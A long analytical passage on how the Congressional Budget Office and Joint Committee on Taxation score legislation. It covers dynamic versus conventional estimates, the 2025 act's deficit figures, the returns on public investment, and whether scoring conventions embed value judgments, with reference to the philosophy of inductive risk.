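*Dynamic Scoring*, which Elmendorf (2015) wrote after six years as CBO's director, gives a similar example for income tax. If rates go up, people will claim more deductions and take more of their pay in untaxed forms, such as health insurance. JCT typically counts both responses. People may also work and save less, but JCT normally leaves those responses out because they would change total output. Even Glenn Hubbard, a former Treasury tax official who commented on the paper, mistakenly gave "working harder" as an example of the behavior included in a conventional estimate.

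CBO made an exception for large immigration bills in 2006, 2007 and 2013. If total employment could not change, every immigrant who found work would have to take a job from someone else, which CBO considered highly implausible.

### From a tax cut to the deficit and back

In a working paper on the 2025 act, CBO (2026) describes how it makes a dynamic estimate. It starts with demand. After a tax cut, households have more money, and CBO estimates how much of it they will spend. It assumes that households unable to borrow or save will spend every extra dollar in the year they receive it. Other households spend two cents of each dollar added to their lifetime income. CBO then applies a multiplier for the effects that follow from this first round of spending:

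change in output = first-round change in demand × demand multiplier

For the 2025 act, the multiplier was 1.15 over one year but 0.50 over two. A policy that directly adds $100 billion to demand would therefore raise output by $115 billion in the first year and lower it by $65 billion in the second. The boost fades partly because the Federal Reserve raises interest rates when inflation picks up.

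By 2030 the estimate no longer depends on demand. It depends on potential output, which is how much the economy can produce without overheating:

growth in potential output ≈ growth in productivity + 0.4 × growth in capital + 0.6 × growth in hours worked

If people work 1 percent more hours, potential output rises by about 0.6 percent, and later by somewhat more as businesses buy equipment for the additional workers.

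Lower tax rates make each extra hour of work pay more, which encourages work, but they also raise people's incomes, so people can afford to work less. CBO estimates both effects. It does the same for benefit cuts, and starts by assuming that people who lose Medicaid coverage work about 2 percent more. Tax breaks for investment lower the return a project must earn to be worthwhile, so businesses invest more and the stock of capital grows.

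Federal borrowing has the opposite effect, because households and businesses that lend to the government have less to lend to private companies. Economists call this crowding out. If a bill permanently raises federal debt by 10 percent of GDP, CBO expects the interest rate on ten-year Treasury notes to rise by almost 0.2 percentage points in the long run. Private investment would then be about 0.9 percent lower each year. More private saving would reduce some of this crowding out by lowering interest rates.

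In the last step, CBO estimates how these changes affect the budget. Elmendorf's rule of thumb is that an extra dollar of output reduces the deficit by 20 to 25 cents, mostly through higher tax revenue. But higher interest rates increase the government's interest payments, including those on existing debt as the Treasury refinances it. CBO repeats the whole calculation until another round makes little difference. A bill that raises output can still cost more on a dynamic basis if the extra interest exceeds the extra revenue.

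### The assumptions that drive the result

Economists disagree widely about how much more people work when their after-tax pay rises. Elmendorf cites a CBO review in which estimates for men and single women ranged from a 0.04 percent to a 0.84 percent increase in hours for each 1 percent rise in after-tax pay, leaving aside the income effect. At those rates, a tax cut that raised after-tax pay by 5 percent would increase hours by 0.2 to 4.2 percent and potential output by roughly 0.1 to 2.5 percent. CBO aims for the middle of the evidence, which is hard to identify when estimates vary this much.

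Assumptions about the Federal Reserve matter most in the early years. When interest rates are already near zero, CBO expects the Federal Reserve to do little to offset a stimulus, so it uses larger multipliers. The same tax cut can therefore have a larger estimated effect on output in a deep recession than in a boom.

Some models also need an assumption about how Congress will close later deficits. Households in these models plan over their whole lives and would refuse to hold government bonds if they expected debt to grow forever relative to the economy. The models therefore have no solution for an unfunded permanent tax cut, so CBO and JCT have to add a later tax increase or spending cut that is not in the bill. Elmendorf admits that this can make a bill look better than it is. He says the agencies usually test more than one such policy and delay it as long as they can, and that the results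 often do not differ much. He would still give these models less weight than simpler growth models, which can analyze a tax cut without assuming a later policy to pay for it.

When Elmendorf presented the paper, the economist Gregory Mankiw objected that a tax cut is incomplete until someone says how the government will eventually pay for it. Paying for a stimulus by cutting Social Security, for example, would have very different long-run effects from paying for it by taxing capital. Mankiw is right about the economics, but CBO would have to choose the method of payment itself when a bill leaves it out, and that choice could decide whether the bill appeared to help the economy.

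An agency with several models also has to decide how much to trust each one. In 2014 JCT analyzed a tax reform by Representative Dave Camp that was almost exactly revenue-neutral on a conventional basis. JCT estimated that the plan would raise output by 0.1 to 1.6 percent and reduce deficits by $50 billion to $700 billion, depending on the model and its settings. A year later Congress began asking for point estimates, and JCT started publishing a single weighted average. For the 2017 tax law, it weighted two models at 40 percent each and a third at 20 percent. Lynch and Gravelle note that JCT disclosed the weights but not each model's results, so readers could no longer see how much the results differed.

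### The rules since 1997

The House has changed its requirements several times:

| Period | Which bills qualified | What the House asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2002 | Major tax bills, as designated by the majority leader | An optional JCT estimate, "for informational purposes only" |
| 2003–2014 | Every bill from the Ways and Means Committee that amended the tax code | A JCT analysis of economic effects, which gave ranges or general conclusions |
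| 2015–2018 | Major tax and direct spending bills | An estimate including economic effects, which CBO and JCT gave as a single figure |
| 2019–2022 | None automatically | Estimates only on request |
| Since 2023 | Major tax and direct spending bills | The same as in 2015–2018 |

Under the 2015 rule, a bill was major if its gross effect on the budget reached 0.25 percent of GDP in any year, or about $45 billion in 2015. The chairman of the House Budget Committee could also designate a spending bill as major, and the chair or vice chair of JCT could designate a tax bill. Budget resolutions for 2016 and 2018 extended similar requirements to the Senate. None of these rules covered annual appropriations.

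Congress had never used a dynamic estimate to enforce its budget rules as of March 2023, when Lynch and Gravelle reviewed the history. The Budget Committees probably could have done so under section 312, which lets them choose which estimates count. But the Senate Budget Committee said in 2015 and 2017 that it wanted dynamic estimates only for information. In 2025 the Senate enforced its limits with conventional estimates, measured against an unusual baseline.

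Timing alone would have made enforcement difficult. CBO published its dynamic estimate of the 2025 House bill 26 days after the House voted. It published its estimate for the final law in February 2026, seven months after the president signed the law.

### Four bills, scored both ways

| Bill | Years | Economy held fixed | Economy allowed to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 immigration bill | First decade | saves about $200 billion* | saves about $200 billion |
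| 2013 immigration bill | Second decade | saves about $700 billion* | saves about $1 trillion |
| Repeal of the Affordable Care Act, 2015 estimate | 2016–2025 | costs $353 billion | costs $137 billion |
| 2017 tax law | 2018–2027 | costs about $1.5 trillion | costs about $1.1 trillion |
| 2025 act, with interest on its own borrowing | 2025–2034 | costs $4.1 trillion | costs $4.2 trillion |

*These estimates already include the additional workers and their taxable pay.

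The immigration figures show only the effects that CBO left out of its cost estimate, such as changes in productivity and interest rates. CBO expected the bill to raise output by about 3 percent by the end of the first decade, mostly by enlarging the labor force. A strictly conventional estimate would have excluded the growth in the labor force, which was the bill's main effect.

CBO estimated that repealing the Affordable Care Act would cost $216 billion less once economic effects were counted, because people would work more. The largest effect came from ending the insurance subsidies. But more work does not always leave people better off, a point that also arose in the dispute over the law's effect on hours worked. For this reason Jason Furman, another economist in the discussion of Elmendorf's paper, wanted CBO to report effects on welfare alongside effects on growth.

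JCT estimated that growth would recover roughly a quarter of the 2017 tax law's cost. The 2025 act extended many of the same tax cuts, but CBO estimated that the act's economic effects would slightly increase its cost. The comparison is not exact, because the agencies used different models and the 2025 act also changed Medicaid, student loans and immigration enforcement.

### How 3.4 became 4.7

In February 2026, CBO (2026) reported in its annual budget outlook that the 2025 act had increased projected deficits by $4.7 trillion. The score at passage had been $3.4 trillion. Washington Examiner's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act will add $4.7 trillion to deficits* called the new figure an increase to CBO's estimate, which could suggest that CBO had found the law to be $1.3 trillion worse than it thought. In fact the two figures measure different things. CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7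 Trillion*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), provides the numbers to connect them:

| Change to the estimate | Adds about | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Score of July 2025, for 2025–2034 | | $3.4 trillion |
| Include interest on the law's own borrowing | $0.7 trillion | $4.1 trillion |
| Include effects on the economy | $0.1 trillion | $4.2 trillion |
| Count 2026–2035 instead | $0.5 trillion | $4.7 trillion |

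The act's economic effects account for only about a tenth of the difference. CBO expected the act to raise GDP by an average of 0.7 percent over the ten years, which would reduce deficits by $280 billion, not counting interest. But it also expected higher interest rates to add $405 billion to the government's interest costs, so the net effect would be to increase deficits by about $125 billion.

Changing the years matters more because the original window began in fiscal year 2025, which had three months left when the law passed. Most of the tax cuts it extended would not have expired until the end of calendar year 2025. Counting 2026 to 2035 replaces fiscal year 2025, when the law did little, with 2035, when it has its full effect.

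The largest part of the difference is interest on the money that the government borrows to pay for the law. Conventional scores leave it out, even though nobody doubts that the government will have to pay it. CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the Budget Committees would have to order any change to the estimates they use for enforcement. CBO already gives the committees' staff a tool to calculate the interest.

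The same omission caused confusion over the House version. Fortune (2025) reported CBO's dynamic estimate as $2.8 trillion, while CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO* put it at $3.4 trillion. Most of the gap was interest on the bill's own borrowing, which American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO’s Dynamic Score of the OBBBA* put at $551 billion.

### Why outside models disagree

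CRFB also collected other groups' estimates of how the act's economic effects would change deficits through 2034:

| Source | Effect on deficits |
|---|---|
| White House Council of Economic Advisers | −$2.1 trillion, with interest |
| Tax Foundation | −$1.0 trillion |
| Tax Policy Center | +$100 billion |
| CBO | +$125 billion, with interest |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | +$420 billion, without interest |
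| Budget Lab at Yale | +$1.6 trillion, with interest |

These estimates do not all measure the same thing. Penn Wharton's figure leaves out interest and CBO's includes it, so the two are further apart than they seem. Without interest, CBO's estimate is a saving of $280 billion, which is $700 billion away from Penn Wharton's.

The Tax Foundation and CBO both expect the law to raise GDP by 0.7 percent, but their budget estimates differ by more than $1.1 trillion. The Tax Foundation's growth figure is for the long run and covers only the major tax provisions. According to CRFB, the Tax Foundation does not account for the effect of additional debt on interest rates or growth. That omission favors any tax cut financed by borrowing, and it is not visible from the growth forecasts alone. Removing the $405 billion of extra interest from CBO's estimate would close about a third of the gap between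 the two budget estimates.

The White House estimate is the most favorable, and it comes from economists working for the president who signed the law. CRFB calls it "far outside of the mainstream". The other five estimates are reason enough to doubt it, since even the saving estimated by the Tax Foundation is less than half as large.

A ten-year dynamic score can also include the years in which a bill helps the economy but omit later years in which it does harm. In *House's One Big Beautiful Bill Modestly Boosts Short-Term Growth, Hurts Long-Term Outlook*, Page reports the Tax Policy Center's estimate that the House version would raise GDP by about 0.4 percent on average from 2026 to 2034, but that within 25 years the larger deficits would leave GDP lower than without the bill.

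Other models show the same problem. In 2003 JCT estimated that the year's tax cuts would increase output for five years and reduce it later in the decade. In 2010 CBO reached a similar conclusion about extending the Bush tax cuts, and it expected the harm to be much greater after 30 years than after 10. Elmendorf thinks the agencies can deal with this by describing long-run effects alongside the score, but Congress would still see a single ten-year number first.

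### What is a dollar of public investment worth?

A dynamic estimate of a highway bill depends on how much a new highway adds to output. In 2016 CBO put the average return on federal investment at about 5 percent, half the return on private investment. Rutgers Bloustein School's *Prisoners of Their Own Device* (2023), an excerpt from an article in *The American Prospect*, explains how CBO got there. CBO estimated that public investment by all levels of government was three-fourths as productive as private investment, with a return of 8 percent. It also found that each federal dollar increased total public investment by only about two-thirds of a dollar, because states and cities cut back their own. Then:

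2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2

With numbers like these, borrowing $50 billion a year for roads, education and research would do almost nothing for GDP, according to the article.

The economist Mark Paul of Rutgers University calls CBO's assumptions "very wrong". He relies on a survey by Pedro Bom and Jenny Ligthart of 68 studies published between 1983 and 2008. It found an average return on public investment of 10 percent in the short run and 16 percent in the long run, twice CBO's 8 percent. Returns were higher for core infrastructure such as roads and airports.

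This is good evidence against the three-fourths figure, but not against the two-thirds. If states still cut their own investment by a third of each federal dollar, a return of 16 percent falls to about 10.7 percent, which is almost exactly the private return implied by CBO's numbers. The survey therefore supports treating federal and private investment as equally productive in the long run, which would be a large change from CBO's assumption, but it doesn't establish that a federal dollar does better. The money that states hold back isn't wasted, since they can spend it on other services or leave it with taxpayers.

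CBO now uses a higher figure for infrastructure. Its 2026 working paper, citing a 2021 report, estimates that an additional dollar of public infrastructure capital raises potential output by 12.4 cents a year, or 9.2 cents after depreciation. CBO does not present this as a correction of the 2016 figure, which also covered education and research and so is not directly comparable. CBO still subtracts any cutback by the states separately.

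Even a high return may not help much in a ten-year score. Elmendorf points out that a new bridge takes time to build, so most of its output comes after the budget window. Money spent on preschool pays off even later, when the children start to work.

### Elmendorf's case and his opponents

Elmendorf thinks CBO and JCT should include effects on the whole economy in the official scores of major bills. His main argument is that no principle separates the behavior they count from the behavior they leave out. A worker who responds to a higher tax by taking more of her pay as health insurance reduces revenue, and so does one who works fewer hours. If the agencies count behavior to make their estimates accurate, they should count both responses.

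He attaches several conditions. Dynamic scoring should apply to spending as well as taxes. It should be automatic only for bills that change spending, revenue or deficits by more than a quarter of a percent of GDP over the whole ten years, which was about $575 billion in 2015. Senior members of both parties on the Budget Committees should be able to request it for other bills. If CBO lacks the time or tools for a careful analysis, it should say so and leave the effects out.

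Opponents answer that the effects are too uncertain. Mankiw has argued that the result will always be controversial when economists disagree about the right model. But he is not simply an opponent, since he and Matthew Weinzierl found that growth could recover about half the revenue lost from a cut in taxes on capital income. Lynch and Gravelle add that JCT can estimate many ordinary tax changes quite precisely because it has good data on incomes and families. Adding an uncertain effect on GDP would make those estimates less reliable.

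Elmendorf replies that many conventional estimates are just as uncertain. Economists have studied hours of work for decades, so everyone can see how much the results vary. But they have much less evidence on some responses that CBO already counts, and the marketplace enrollment forecasts show how large the errors can be. Hubbard argues that leaving out the effect on GDP means assuming it is zero, which is almost certainly wrong for a large tax reform or immigration bill.

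A bill's effect on the economy sometimes changes its budget total very little, however. For the 2025 act, the effects of growth and interest rates nearly canceled out, so ignoring them changed the total by only 3 percent. For repealing the Affordable Care Act, ignoring economic effects accounted for $216 billion of the $353 billion estimated cost. These comparisons depend on CBO's dynamic estimates being correct, and Elmendorf concedes that such estimates are hard to check even years later.

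Opponents also worry about political pressure. A small change in one assumption about hours of work could change a tax bill's score by hundreds of billions of dollars, and the majority party in Congress chooses CBO's director. Elmendorf says that in six years nobody in authority in Congress tried to dictate an estimate or an assumption to him, but dynamic estimates had no official role in those years. Peter Orszag, who also spoke in the discussion and favored dynamic scoring, wanted Congress to protect the office by making the director's appointment formally bipartisan.

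Some people defend conventional scoring because it leaves a margin for error. If growth turns out better than assumed, the deficit will be smaller than expected. Elmendorf rejects this argument because he thinks CBO should not push Congress toward smaller deficits by overstating costs. Conventional scoring also doesn't always leave such a margin, since economic effects can raise a bill's cost, as they did for the 2025 act and would have done for the Affordable Care Act.

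Publishing economic effects in a separate report, as Congress does now, avoids many of these problems. Elmendorf objects that lawmakers will pay less attention to such a report, but in 2025 the alternative seems to have been no estimate of those effects at all. CBO had not finished its analysis when the House voted, so the official score would still have been conventional under his own conditions.

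### Is it neutral to count growth from tax cuts but not from spending?

From 2003 to 2014, the House required an analysis of economic effects for tax bills but not for spending bills. These analyses never changed an official score. If they had, tax and spending bills could have been scored quite unequally.

Suppose a tax cut and a research program each cost $100 billion over ten years before counting economic effects, and each raises output by a total of $80 billion. If an extra dollar of output reduces the deficit by 25 cents, growth offsets $20 billion of the cost in both cases.

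| | Conventional score | Dynamic score for tax cuts only | Dynamic score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Research program | 100 | 100 | 80 |

The two policies have the same effect on the economy and the budget, so the tax cut looks cheaper in the middle column only because of the rule.

Better knowledge of taxes would not explain why the rule covered tax bills but not spending bills, because the rule did not depend on the quality of the evidence. It covered even tax bills that JCT's models could not analyze, for which JCT wrote a few general paragraphs, and it excluded spending bills however much research existed. Hubbard does think that the effects of tax changes are easier to estimate over short and medium horizons. But estimates of how people respond to after-tax pay vary by a factor of about twenty, which gives little reason to trust them more than 68 studies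 of public investment.

Convenience may partly explain this, because the rule applied to one committee that deals with taxes, and JCT already had models for that committee's bills. Even so, applying the rule to official scores would have been a value choice, because it would have favored private over public investment without anyone having to argue that private investment was better.

Supporters of the rule also had a fair complaint. Conventional scoring tends to overstate the cost of cutting tax rates and understate the cost of expanding benefits, because it ignores that people may work more in the first case and less in the second. Counting economic effects for both taxes and spending would correct both errors, but counting them only for taxes would correct only the first and create a new bias against public investment.

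The present rule is more balanced because it covers direct spending. CBO's analysis of the 2025 act included the effects of lower taxes, work requirements, air traffic control improvements and reduced college enrollment. The rule still excludes annual appropriations, and Elmendorf notes that about half of nondefense appropriations pay for infrastructure, education, training and research. The exclusion has a practical basis, since the Budget Act already exempts appropriations bills from ordinary cost estimates and they rarely depart far enough from the baseline to count as major. But the rule lets certain chairmen order a dynamic estimate of a smaller tax bill and not of an appropriations bill, and the senior minority member of the House Budget Committee cannot order either.

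## Are these conventions value judgments, and could the office avoid them?

CBO stays out of policy choices because it thinks value judgments belong to elected members of Congress. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can advise decision makers without making such judgments. Budget scoring is a hard case for those who think experts can, because CBO has to turn an uncertain forecast into one number that can determine whether a bill passes.

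### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgments as part of their ordinary work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of error in accepting a claim "inductive risk". It involves values because different errors harm different people.

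Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. He pointed out that a batch of polio vaccine that is very probably free of live virus may be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single standard of evidence suits both uses. Rudner had expected this reply, and answered that a scientist who states a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. That may be so, but a doctor who is told the probability can still apply her own standard, which she couldn't do if she were told only that the vaccine is safe.

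Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at decisions that scientists make before they reach a result. In studies of the chemical dioxin, pathologists had to say which slides of rat livers showed cancer, and some slides were borderline. Counting those as cancer risks a false alarm, while not counting them risks missing a real danger. Any probability calculated from the slides already depends on these decisions, so a scientist who reports only the probability still hasn't left all of them to someone else.

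CBO's analysts face borderline evidence too, as when they had to decide how much they could infer about a national insurance mandate from the one in Massachusetts. Douglas says in a 2009 book that values may affect how much evidence an expert demands but must not replace evidence. On her view, a CBO analyst may consider how much harm an underestimate would do, but must not lower a bill's cost estimate out of a wish to see it pass.

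### Which figure is in the middle?

Suppose analysts agree on the odds for a bill. It will cost nothing with probability 0.6, 100 with probability 0.3, and 300 with probability 0.1. CBO says that it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, but the middle could mean several things here. The median is 0, because the cost is more likely than not to be zero. The mean is

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 300 = 60

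and halfway between the lowest and highest outcomes is 150. A Congress with a limit of 50 on new deficits could pass the bill if the score were the median but would face a point of order if it were the mean.

Which figure is best depends on how much each kind of error matters. Suppose first that an error of 1 does the same harm in either direction, and then that an underestimate does three times as much harm as an overestimate of the same size. The table gives the average harm for each figure CBO might report:

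| Reported score | Errors equally bad | Underestimates three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 180 |
| 60 | 72 | 144 |
| 100 | 80 | 120 |
| 300 | 240 | 240 |

The best figure is 0 in the first case and 100 in the second. In general, if underestimates are *k* times as bad as overestimates, the best figure is the lowest one with at least a *k*/(*k* + 1) chance of covering the actual cost. For *k* = 3, that chance is 75 percent, so 0 is too low because it covers the cost only 60 percent of the time, while 100 covers it 90 percent of the time. Zero remains best until underestimates are one and a half times as bad, and 300 becomes best only when they are more than nine times as bad.

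The analysts in this example agree on the facts, so more research would not settle which figure to publish. Rudner's argument therefore applies to a point estimate even when Jeffrey's probabilities are available, because someone has to convert them into one number.

CBO does have a good reason to choose the mean. If Congress passed a hundred bills like this one, with unrelated outcomes, they would cost about 6,000, which is the sum of their means, while their medians would add up to 0. An office that wants its scores to match the growth in federal debt should therefore report means, whatever it thinks of overspending. If Congress fears underestimates more than overestimates, it can set a lower limit on deficits without changing the estimates. Members would then decide how cautious to be, which is roughly the division of labor Jeffrey had in mind.

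### Would a range avoid the problem?

In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), Katie Steele observed that advisors can rarely report exactly what they believe. Scientists who write for the UN's climate panel, for example, have to use a fixed set of terms for likelihood and confidence. If a scientist's belief falls between two terms, she must choose one, and that choice depends on whether she would rather overstate or understate a danger. CBO's format is even less flexible because it allows only one number.

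Gregor Betz defended value-free advice the following year. He thinks experts can weaken their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them, by giving a range, calling an outcome possible, or stating what would follow from an assumption. In the example, the analysts are certain that "the bill will cost between 0 and 300," so they can say it without deciding which error is worse.

The economist Charles Manski has proposed something similar for CBO. In *Remarks Related to "Fiscal Uncertainty and How to Deal with It"*, he objects to "incredible certitude", the habit of making exact predictions from assumptions that the evidence can't support. His example is the Affordable Care Act, for which CBO gave Congress an estimate of ten-year savings with no measure of uncertainty. He wants CBO to publish a low and a high score for each bill. He admits that the office has an admirable reputation for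 impartiality and that it might be best to leave its current practice alone. But he worries that the agreement to accept CBO's scores will eventually break down if the office presents them with more confidence than is justified.

Manski reports that academics tend to like the idea and that people with experience in Washington tend to be skeptical. Some skeptics say that members of Congress can't deal with uncertainty. Others describe Congress as a game between opponents, in which admitting uncertainty could make the result worse. Joyce's warning that each side would quote the convenient end of a range is a version of the second argument. His other objection was that budget rules require a single number.

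When Congress needs one number, Manski proposes that CBO use a fixed convention to pick a point within the range. If the convention is the mean, CBO would report a range of 0 to 300 for the example bill and count it as 60 for enforcement. Supporters could still quote 0 publicly, but they could not use it to defeat a point of order. Choosing the convention would raise the question of which errors are worse, but Congress could settle that for all bills before anyone knew which ones the choice would help.

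The range itself poses a harder problem, because analysts can rarely name a highest possible cost and would have to decide how much of the distribution to include. In the example, a range that covers 90 percent of outcomes runs from 0 to 100 and leaves out the outcome of 300, which accounts for half of the mean. Analysts can have Betz's certainty only with a range so wide that it may be useless, and an analyst who narrows the range has to ask how bad it would be to miss the worst outcome.

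A more promising option is to say how the estimate changes with a particular assumption. CBO did this for a provision of the 2025 reconciliation law that exempts more drugs for rare diseases from price negotiation. It estimated a ten-year cost of $8.8 billion. Fierce Healthcare's *Expanded price negotiation exemption for orphan drugs to cost Medicare $8.8B* reports that the cost would be $10.9 billion if Medicare made all formulations of a drug negotiable in the same year, and $6.7 billion if it treated some formulations as separate drugs. Readers who know what Medicare plans to do can choose among the three figures, while Congress still has a single estimate for budget enforcement.

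### Three tests

Inductive risk concerns uncertain facts, but many of the conventions described earlier involve no such uncertainty. People can agree on what a tax cut will do in year eleven and still disagree about whether to count it. Three questions help identify which of these conventions are value judgments.

Three questions help show whether a convention is a value judgment. The first is whether more evidence would settle the disagreement over it. If it would, the disagreement is at least mainly about facts. The second is whether a different convention would reverse the ranking of two bills. The third is whether the convention predictably favors some group or interest. Some conventions are arbitrary but harmless. For example, CBO could write an increase in the deficit as a negative number instead of a positive one. No evidence could prove either practice correct, but the change wouldn't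 make any bill look better or worse.

| Convention | Would evidence settle it? | Can it reverse a ranking? | Whom does it favor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Yes, between an extension and a new program | People who benefit from the policies it continues |
| Budget window | No | Yes, between early and late costs | People who gain now, over later taxpayers |
| Scope | No | Yes, when costs move to someone else | The federal government, over states, borrowers and patients |
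| Behavioral assumptions | Mostly | Yes | Nobody consistently, if analysts aim for the mean |
| Economic effects | Their size, in principle; which bills to cover, no | Yes | Supporters of tax cuts, if the rule covers only taxes |

The simplest example of a reversal is that changing the length of the budget window can change which of two bills looks more expensive. Suppose one bill costs 5 a year from the start and another costs 12 a year from year eight. Over ten years the first costs 50 and the second 36. Over twenty years they cost 100 and 156. Both calculations are correct, but a Congress that can afford only one of the bills will choose differently depending on which it sees.

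The choice of baseline can change how unlike proposals rank by cost, though not how proposals dealing with the same tax cut rank. Suppose extending a tax cut would cost 360 under current law and a new child benefit would cost 200, so the benefit has the lower score. If the baseline already includes the extension, the tax cut scores as 0 and the benefit still scores as 200, which reverses the order without any change to either bill. In the 2025 baseline dispute, the Senate gave this advantage to one set of expiring provisions but not to another.

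The first test gives a different result for behavioral assumptions, because they concern questions of fact, such as how many people will buy insurance in response to a penalty. CBO revised its answer to that question when it got better evidence. Values still have a minor influence on how the office chooses a figure from conflicting studies and when it starts to use new evidence, as with the delayed revision of the mandate estimate.

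Every convention favors someone in a particular case, so the third test includes the word "predictably" to exclude accidents. An error in a forecast of drug prices might help one party this year and the other in five years. But a ten-year cutoff always favors bills that postpone costs, and drafters know this before they start writing.

By these tests, the baseline, the window, the scope and the decision about which bills get a dynamic estimate are all value choices. CBO cannot avoid these choices by collecting more data. At best, it can show the result under more than one convention, as it did for the 2025 tax law and for federal loans, but it still has to decide which result goes in the first table.

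### Can CBO leave the choices to Congress?

CBO's supporters can best defend it by accepting most of this and arguing that the value judgments mostly belong to Congress. Congress wrote the baseline rules into section 257, chose the budget window and decided how to account for loans. When CBO applies those rules, it makes a conditional statement of the kind Betz recommends: given the conventions Congress has adopted, this bill costs $200 billion. Unlike CBO's director, the members who chose the conventions have to face voters.

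I
find no flaw in this defense for a rule like the treatment of expiring taxes, where the statute leaves CBO nothing to decide.

The appeal to delegation works less well where Congress has said nothing. No statute tells CBO how many people will claim a new benefit, or whether "the middle" is a mean or a median. Delegation also doesn't protect people who had no say in the conventions that leave out their costs, such as state governments, student borrowers and the taxpayers of 2050.

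A majority can also change a convention for a single bill. Elected members approved the Senate's 2025 baseline, so the argument from delegation supports it as much as it supports section 257. The objection to the Senate's baseline is that members chose it knowing which bill it would help. A rule has a much better claim to be fair if its writers could not tell whose bills it would favor.

The second part of the defense is that if CBO treats every bill the same way, its scores can rank bills correctly even when all the scores are wrong. Suppose two bills will really cost 100 and 150, and CBO overestimates both by 20 percent. It reports 120 and 180, so the cheaper bill still looks cheaper. But if the budget resolution allows 110, the error blocks the cheaper bill even though its real cost is within the limit. Much of a score's power comes from fixed limits of this kind.

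The errors also have to be alike. CBO may overestimate what people will do to avoid a penalty and underestimate how many drugs they will take when the drugs are free. Its estimates for a bill that relies on the first response and a bill that relies on the second will then be wrong in opposite directions, however consistently it applies its methods. Consistency does guarantee that the method doesn't depend on who sponsors a bill, which matters to both parties.

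### Value choices and partisan bias

Value choices are separate from partisan bias, though critics of CBO often treat the first as evidence of the second. Partisan bias would mean that CBO gave the same bill a different score if the other party had written it. The ten-year window favors postponed costs whether a Republican postpones a tax increase or a Democrat postpones a benefit. Even an office with the best possible conventions could be biased if it applied them dishonestly to help one party.

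CBO has evaluated its own projections for decades. In *CBO's Revenue Forecasting Record* (2015), the office found that its revenue projections had been a bit too high on average, and more so for years further ahead, mostly because recessions are hard to predict. Its projections were about as accurate as those of other government agencies. CBO has found much the same when comparing its economic forecasts with those of the administration and private forecasters. An office that skewed its forecasts to favor one party would probably stand out from the others, unless they all skewed theirs the same way.

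These reviews test the baseline more than they test scores. To find partisan bias in scores, one would need many bills with known costs, sorted by the party that wrote them. Most bills never become law, and for those that do, nobody can observe what the budget would have been otherwise. What remains is a short list of large or disputed estimates for which later evidence suggests the direction of the error:

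| Estimate | Party behind the bill | What happened later | Whom the error helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare drug benefit, 2003 | Republican | It cost less than expected | Opponents |
| Marketplace subsidies and Medicaid expansion, 2010 | Democratic | They cost less than expected in 2016 | Opponents |
| CLASS long-term care program, 2010 | Democratic | The saving never came | Supporters |
| Ending the mandate penalty, 2017 | Republican | The saving was probably too high | Supporters |
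| Medicare drug provisions, 2022 | Democratic | CBO now expects a cost instead of a saving | Supporters |
| Wider exemption from drug price negotiation, 2025 | Republican | CBO raised the cost by 80 percent | Supporters |

The first row concerns the law that created Medicare's drug benefit, known as Part D. CBO estimated that the law would increase mandatory spending by $395 billion from 2004 to 2013, and after the law passed, CBO said it had no reason to revise the figure. The program ended up costing less, which Park's *CBO Findings Refute the Medicare Part D Myth* attributes mainly to a nationwide slowdown in drug spending and lower enrollment than expected. For the last row, the Medicare Rights Center reports that CBO raised its estimate from $4.9 billion to $8.8 billion to reflect the scope of the change more accurately.

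Each party had one error that hurt its bill and two that helped. Six disputed cases are far too few to prove that CBO is unbiased, and the dollar amounts differ enormously, but the cases make it hard to argue that the office consistently favors one side. If anything, they suggest that errors may tend to help whoever is trying to pass a bill, perhaps because drafters keep the provisions that score well and drop the ones that don't. Choosing provisions this way would produce that pattern even if CBO's errors were random.

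### The Medicare drug-benefit dispute of 2026

The 2022 reconciliation act, usually called the Inflation Reduction Act, changed Medicare's drug coverage in three ways. It requires the government to negotiate the prices of some drugs, makes manufacturers pay rebates when their prices rise faster than inflation, and redesigns Part D to limit what patients pay. CBO expected the three provisions to reduce deficits by $129 billion from 2022 to 2031. Negotiation would save $96 billion and the rebates $63 billion, while the redesign would cost $30 billion.

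In February 2026, CBO raised its projection of Part D spending over the next decade by about $600 billion. The Republican chairmen of three House committees wrote to the office in May to ask why. Their letter, published by the House Budget Committee (2026), quotes CBO as saying that costs per enrollee had grown by 20 percent in 2024, 42 percent in 2025 and 35 percent in 2026, when it had expected roughly 5 percent. The committee's press release, *Chairmen Arrington, Smith, and Guthrie demand answers from CBO on “stunning” increase* (2026), called the revision a sign of "significant failures in CBO's ability to accurately score major legislation".

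CBO answered on July 29 in a letter, *Developments in CBO's Projections for Medicare Part D*. CBO wrote that negotiation and rebates had saved less than it estimated, and that the redesign had cost significantly more because people were using more prescription drugs than it had expected. It now projects that the three provisions together will increase deficits from 2022 to 2031.

The chairmen responded the same day in *Chairmen Arrington, Guthrie, and Smith, React After CBO Confirms Democrats’ Drug Pricing* (House Budget Committee, 2026), which stated that CBO had confirmed that the law "drove a $700 billion increase in deficit spending". CBO did not say that the law had added $700 billion to deficits, though the chairmen were right that the promised saving had turned into a cost and that CBO's error was large.

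| | CBO's finding about the law | The $700 billion |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The effect of three provisions on deficits | The rise in projected Part D spending, from all causes |
| Years | 2022–2031 | Through 2035 |
| Compared with | No such provisions | An earlier CBO projection that already included them |
| Amount | A net cost, with no new total | About $700 billion |

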